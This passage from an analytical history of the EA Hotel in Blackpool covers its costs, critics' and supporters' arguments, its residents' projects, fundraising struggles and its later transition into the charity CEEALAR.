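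A commenter produced the most damaging figures by comparing the job of running the hotel with earning money to donate. Someone capable of running it well might otherwise give away $75,000 to $150,000 a year. With the sixteen guest rooms 80 per cent full, those lost donations come to about $6,000 to $12,000 per guest. Adding them to the $7,300 budget gives a total cost of $13,300 to $19,300 per guest each year. Colbourn's frugal year in London cost about $19,200, so Blackpool would save nothing at the top of that range.

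A resident replied that sharing chores saves work, and that the six or so people then at the hotel each cooked for everyone one night a week. The commenter agreed that shared houses were a good idea but said this was no reason to take the manager's job, and that cooking together saves less work once there are more than six to ten people. The resident then suggested that a talented manager could create a culture that made all the guests more effective. The commenter pointed out that Colbourn had described the job as mostly operations work, which would leave little time for that.

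I think these figures strengthen the case for hiring locally. An experienced Blackpool hotelier would have had the skills the job needed, and hiring one would not have meant losing $75,000 a year in planned donations. Colbourn was right that somebody had to keep the project on course, but he was living there and could have done that himself at first.

### Research without supervisors

On 18 June another commenter questioned whether free time and a quiet room would produce useful research. The commenter thought online courses might work well, but argued that junior researchers without a supervisor don't know which questions matter, what they need to learn first or what they are overlooking. Even if they find something, the commenter added, they may not know how to write it up, where to get criticism or which journal to send it to, so nobody hears about it. The commenter suggested that experts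 should apply with larger projects and visit regularly to guide the juniors working on them.

Colbourn said the hotel was open to research groups. He also thought that supervisors could help remotely, if any were available, and that guests could help each other, since many people in the movement had postgraduate degrees. He added that plenty of useful work consists of collating existing knowledge, as in review articles, books and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. This seems too optimistic about meta-analyses in particular. A beginner can easily combine studies that don't belong together or miss flaws that make a study worthless, and a supervisor would catch those mistakes. His answer works better for people who already know how to do research and mainly need time.

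A reader of Slate Star Codex raised a related problem by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which freed brilliant people from teaching and all other duties. Feynman thought that when they ran out of ideas, they had nothing else to do, felt guilty and got stuck. On this view, even experienced researchers need some contact with students or experiments, which the hotel did not offer, although it did provide company at dinner.

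### Rooms or money

One commenter asked Colbourn which problem he was trying to solve. The commenter saw no reason to limit the hotel to people without money if the benefit came from effective altruists living together. If the benefit came from freeing people from paid work, the commenter argued, Colbourn could fund them directly and let them choose where to live. The commenter also mentioned a proposal to pay for talented young people to live near Harvard and MIT. Someone replied that because grants would cost more, funders would want proposals and stricter selection, which would keep out many people who could do good work.

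Alexander also drew on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He argued that competing for grants tempts researchers to choose topics that sound best on an application or that will produce a small result before the money runs out. He thought a hotel that accepted anyone making an honest effort would leave them freer to choose the work they considered most important.

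A funder who asks so few questions invites abuse, but *Practically-A-Book Review* suggests that easy access to a room in Blackpool is "less exploitable" than easy access to a grant of several thousand dollars. Almost anyone would like free cash, but far fewer people want to move to a seaside town in northern England, eat vegan food and spend their evenings discussing how to do the most good, and most of those who do are probably sincere.

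I find this the best argument for the hotel over grants, but it has two weaknesses. Having to move to Blackpool also rules out sincere people with children, a partner's job to consider or a lease they can't leave. And people who are sincere may not be capable. A reader who had lived in a communal house of similar size recalled that the best residents soon found other opportunities while the less impressive ones stayed as long as they could. The two-year limit would help only if the hotel enforced it. If the hotel became popular, it would also have to choose between applicants, who would again feel pressure to look good on paper.

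Another reader found it odd for a movement devoted to measuring results to back a project that appealed to people because it didn't measure them. Colbourn could reply that he was measuring the cost and taking a chance on the results, but someone would eventually have to assess what the guests had done.

### Wider attention

Alexander published his post on 21 August. He reported that a Facebook poll had drawn 115 expressions of interest and that the hotel had three residents, a number Maxwell corrected to around six. Alexander said he had no idea whether the hotel was a good use of time or money, but he found it "endearing". It reminded him of the monasteries that Henry VIII had closed, and of a future in which a modest basic income let people live simply among others who shared their interests.

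The comments on the post were livelier about Blackpool than about effective altruism. One reader noted that the description of the town seemed to get worse as the post went on, from a beach resort at the start to abandoned by the end. Maxwell replied that the residents found it nicer than they had expected and that it certainly didn't feel abandoned on a Saturday night. Colbourn hoped the cellar would serve as a nuclear shelter and had written that it already had bathroom plumbing. Another commenter, who had painted the cellar, said the plumbing was gone and had left holes in the wall of one room.

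National press coverage included the interview in The Times and The Economist's *Daytrippers and utilitarians* (2018), which reported that the newcomers had caused little stir among the neighbours, although one hotelier was annoyed about the noise from a recent party.

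## The first residents and the search for outside money

The hotel was already open when Colbourn published his plan on 4 June 2018, and he invited friends to visit. The first long-term resident, who was studying machine learning, had moved in by 12 July and defended the hotel in the comments under *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*. This was probably John Maxwell, who was living there by August.

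About six people lived in the hotel by late August, and effective altruists from London held retreats there at the end of the month. When the EA Hotel first appealed for money, on 27 December, about twenty residents filled all the rooms, and newcomers could get only dormitory beds until the end of March.

The national press began covering the hotel while it was still filling up. According to Colbourn, The Economist found the story on Scott Alexander's blog and printed its article in September, although a resident had refused to comment and Colbourn had asked for more time. A reporter from The Times then booked a call with him, but came to the door with a photographer at the time of the call. She told him the paper would publish anyway, so he let her in to interview people. He thought the article could have been worse, but complained that it contained errors he had tried to correct. Those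 errors make it more likely that the article's price for the hotel was a simple mistake. He turned down about twenty further requests, mainly because he and others in the movement feared that mass coverage would distort its ideas.

### What the residents worked on

Toon Alfrink's project RAISE was making an online course in AI safety. In July 2018 it had about $10,000, enough to keep a small team in the Bay Area for a month, according to *RAISE is looking for full-time content developers* (2018). RAISE therefore decided to move its course writers in September to Blackpool, where they would live for free.

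At least part of the RAISE team came to the hotel. The guests listed in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 2* (2019) include Alfrink, Hoagy Cunningham, and Davide Zagami, who led the work on the course. Cunningham was adapting Paul Christiano's writing on iterated amplification and adding exercises. Iterated amplification is a proposal for training powerful AI by repeatedly combining human judgement with help from weaker systems. The free rooms let RAISE stretch a very small budget, but it later closed.

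The guests also included Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson of Convergence, a group researching strategy for the long-term future. Shovelain had founded the group, and Kristoffersson was a former Ericsson software engineer who had helped organise the first AI Safety Camp. Linda Linsefors, who had also organised a camp, was studying more machine learning. As Colbourn had expected, some people from the camp became his guests.

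Among the other guests, Max Carpendale wrote about whether invertebrates can feel, and Chris Leong about the ethics of infinite worlds. Saulius Šimčikas researched animal welfare for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement. Denisa Pop organised events with EA Netherlands and offered mental health sessions. Arron Branton was learning to program and building a video game whose earnings would help people in the poorest countries.

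Derek Foster's work shows how hard it is to tell what difference the hotel made. While living there, he co-wrote a chapter of the 2019 Global Happiness Policy Report on how health services could consider people's own sense of wellbeing when setting priorities. He then got a job at Rethink Priorities. In a later case study, the EA Hotel said he would have done similar work without the hotel, but perhaps to a lower standard.

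Alfrink also surveyed nineteen of the twenty residents in January 2019, and the results partly address the fear that the hotel would collect people whom funders had turned down. Five, about a quarter, had applied unsuccessfully for jobs or grants at effective altruist organisations, and four had never applied. Three had previously worked for such organisations or received grants from them, and seven then worked for one and paid for or contributed towards their stay. On average the residents had 4.6 years of university education and nearly five years of relevant work experience. Thirteen were interested in AI safety or the far future, four in animal welfare and three in global poverty, though some named several causes.

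Fifteen of the nineteen said they would be doing the same work elsewhere, but that they could do 2.2 times as much of it on average at the hotel. If that is right, a little over half of their work was additional, and at £6,000 a resident, each extra year of work cost the hotel roughly £11,000, less than a year of frugal living in London. But residents later estimated that they did 40 productive hours a week at the hotel and would have done 29 elsewhere, a ratio of only 1.4. If all 29 hours would have gone to the same projects, each extra year cost nearly £22,000, and London would have been cheaper. The true cost depends on how many of the 29 hours would have gone to paid jobs, which can't be worked out from the averages.

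Two of the other four residents would have taken ordinary jobs and donated $6,000 a year between them, or about £2,300 each. Colbourn had guessed in June that a guest might otherwise donate a couple of thousand pounds a year, which was about right for these two.

### How the hotel differed from the plan

By the winter, the hotel was fuller and somewhat stricter than Colbourn had proposed, but it still had no full-time manager.

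| | Plan in June 2018 | Practice in the winter of 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 16 guests and a manager | about 20 |
| Cost per resident | £5,700 a year | about £6,000 a year |
| Length of stay | up to two years | mostly 3 to 12 months |
| Checks on work | voluntary meetings, perhaps a report every three months | a weekly one-to-one talk |
| Management | one full-time manager on £20,000 | Colbourn and Alfrink, the latter part-time |

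Long-term guests also had to describe their work for the hotel's website. Colbourn had hoped to spare people formal supervision, but the managers learned much more from the weekly talks than they would have from a quarterly page. They could spot a stalled project and advise its owner before a year had gone by.

Admission remained easy, and Colbourn told readers of the EA Hotel's December appeal that most applicants had got in. The few he turned away did not seem to understand effective altruism and had unrelated projects. The hotel planned to raise its standard as rooms became scarce. By the spring Colbourn suggested that, when there was space, a guest's work should be at least as valuable as giving the money spent on hosting them to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. This was probably a lower bar than the previous June, when he had compared guests with the most effective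 charities.

The hotel had also begun asking guests with salaries, or with enough savings to last more than two years, to cover the cost of their stay. This reduced the amount needed from donors without excluding people who had no money. Donors were therefore not paying the full cost of the seven residents with jobs, who were among the easiest to defend.

### Why the money ran short

Colbourn paid for the first year as promised, but his plan for the next few years, set out in *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, depended on cryptocurrency markets keeping at least a third of their value. Ether fell from about $600 on the day he wrote this to about $120 on 27 December, a fifth of its earlier price.

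Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, fell only by about half over the same months, from roughly $7,500 to $3,700. Colbourn's condition referred to the markets in general, and he did not publish what he still held, so falling prices alone may not have made his plan fail. But his remaining wealth was clearly not enough to fund the hotel comfortably. In October 2019 he wrote that giving more would mean considering the loss of his financial independence, which he was not ready for.

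The hotel's success in attracting guests made its need for outside money more urgent. With costs of about £10,000 a month, its money would last until May 2019. Colbourn had wanted several donors from the start, and the hotel now needed them to stay open.

The EA Hotel set two fundraising targets. The lower, £130,000, would pay for thirteen months. Added to the five months already funded, this would reach the eighteen-month standard the hotel was aiming for. The higher, £300,000, would also buy the derelict hotel next door and make room for fifteen more people. The building would cost £50,000 to £55,000 and the first repairs another £20,000. That would leave about £95,000 of the extra £170,000, enough to support fifteen people for just over a year at £6,000 each a year.

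The appeal also described a much longer-term vision of a street of hotels housing more than 300 people, and perhaps of Blackpool repeating the rise of the Bay Area. One reader wanted the existing hotel to continue but thought any expansion needed a careful cost-benefit analysis first, and asked whether donors could fund the two separately. Colbourn replied that they could in theory, but money for running costs would free him to spend his own on the building next door. He thought the expansion was a bargain because a door in the wall would let both buildings share a kitchen, laundry and staff. He also preferred adding rooms to becoming more selective.

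The reader had the better argument about timing, because the hotel had been open for about half a year and few of its projects could have produced much by then. Asking for expansion money at the same time also made a modest request for money to stay open look like part of a much more speculative one.

### The arguments over funding in 2019

By late March 2019 the hotel expected to be about £5,000 a month short from May, and warned that it would have to start giving guests notice within a month. A forum member who had booked a stay was puzzled that such a popular project could not raise money, and offered $100 for the best argument against donating in *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* (2019). One possible explanation was that the people most excited about free rooms were those who might need one and had little to donate.

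The prize post compared funding the hotel with employing a researcher at an established organisation. If the researcher cost £60,000 a year, the same money would support ten people in Blackpool. The hotel would then be the better choice if more than one in ten were as good as the researcher, even if the rest achieved nothing. The £60,000 was an invented figure, and the threshold depends on it. At £40,000, the hotel would need about one in seven.

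Peter McCluskey's comment received 33 votes, twelve more than any other. McCluskey was moderately confident that one well-vetted researcher was better than ten people chosen at random. This view came from investing in start-ups, where McCluskey had at first backed anyone with a good idea, done badly, and learned to look for unusually competent founders. McCluskey expected the best 5 per cent of new charities to be more than ten times as valuable as the average. McCluskey also counted the hotel's emphasis on low rent against it, because the effective altruists whose judgement McCluskey most respected did not seem to care much about rent.

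This is a good argument against funding people at random, but the residents were not a random group. Excluding the seven with jobs, Alfrink's survey covered twelve people, three of whom had already worked for an effective altruist organisation or won a grant from one. That rate of one in four passes the test in the prize post fairly easily. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small grant is not the same as a research job and the numbers are tiny. Still, it suggests the hotel was doing better than McCluskey feared.

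Another commenter argued that donors could not judge the hotel without judging its guests, and that the short profiles on its website were not enough for that. A donor who found a promising guest might as well fund that person directly. Colbourn compared the hotel to a venture capital fund, which saves investors the work of choosing each company. But investors usually choose a fund by its record, and the hotel did not yet have one. Brendon, a third commenter, thought the guests should pay for their stay, since thirteen weeks of work at $15 an hour would cover a year. That would suit someone who could easily find such work, but it would bring back the interruptions the hotel was supposed to remove.

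A supporter who was already donating warned that if the hotel admitted almost anyone and failed, funders might refuse to try a more selective version that could have worked. Donors also had a reason to wait for each other. A donation that paid for one month funded one month of work, but much of the hoped-for value depended on the hotel surviving long enough to show that it worked, which required other people to give too. Colbourn had considered collecting pledges that would take effect only if enough people joined in.

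Matt Goldenberg, who had lived at the hotel for about three months, answered criticism of its admissions in *The Case for The EA Hotel*. He argued that nobody can reliably judge people with no track record, so it is better to let them start and see how they do. The model was the Founder Institute, a programme for new entrepreneurs that accepts most applicants but graduates only about 30 per cent. The hotel had copied the programme's easy admission but not yet its strict standards for graduating. It held weekly talks and was working on stricter checks, but Goldenberg did not say how many guests had failed them.

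Goldenberg's evidence about daily life was more persuasive. A resident who understood research methods helped one organisation design a randomised trial, and a programmer automated a slow part of another's work. Cheap rooms in separate towns would not have produced these exchanges. A reader objected that only a few residents were founding anything, while many were studying or blogging. Goldenberg replied that research is a project too. The January survey supports both of them. Of the fifteen people who would have done the same work elsewhere, seven were doing independent research and five were trying to start charities.

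The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects, did not support the hotel in its spring round. One of its grant-makers published the reasoning in April. The grant-maker liked the hotel as a safety net for people taking risks, and thought the movement should reward someone who had acted on an idea that others only discussed. The grant-maker also thought that moving to Blackpool required some dedication, which might create a strong working culture.

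The same dedication worried the grant-maker, who thought that young people looking for direction could be easy targets for anyone seeking influence over them, and that a group of frustrated outsiders might come into conflict with the rest of the movement. Colbourn replied that the residents' average age was about 28 and that many of them travelled to events elsewhere. The grant-maker had also criticised the hotel for seeking press coverage, but mostly withdrew this criticism after hearing how the reporters had come to be there.

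The remaining worry was that nobody was in charge of the hotel. Colbourn admitted that he did not want the job permanently, and Alfrink was leaving within a couple of months. The grant-maker thought the hotel was more likely than most projects to do net harm, though not serious harm, but still favoured funding it for another year in a later round. Buying the building next door seemed much less certain.

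CEA also declined to support the hotel through EA Grants, and staffing was among its concerns. It offered to help find a manager and perhaps to pay part of the salary if someone else covered the general costs. But Colbourn had put off hiring a manager because he wasn't sure he could pay one.

### From the EA Hotel to CEEALAR

Small donors kept the hotel going. It had hoped to wait until December 2019 for its next appeal, but had to publish one in October because it was running out of money. Donations first extended its funds to the end of the year. By 5 November they had extended them to the beginning of February 2020, at a reduced cost of about £5,100 a month (EA Hotel, 2019, *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*). Later that month, CEEALAR (2019) calculated in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 7* that residents had spent about 45 per cent of their time there on AI safety and other work on threats to humanity's survival.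 Colbourn bought the building next door for £47,000, a little less than estimated in the appeal, and later gave it to CEEALAR, the registered charity that the project became in 2020.

Costs rose, and CEEALAR's website listed them at just under £1,100 per person a month, more than double the 2018 figure. CEEALAR (2025) reported 66 grantees that year, with about twenty staying at a time, and new leadership since the summer. It had about four months of funding left, needed £30,000 to repair a roof at risk of collapse, and was £330,000 short for 2026. It planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for ten to fifteen people alongside its open-ended stays, partly because funders find a structured programme easier to assess. AISafety.com, a directory of AI safety resources, planned an event at the hotel for September 2026.
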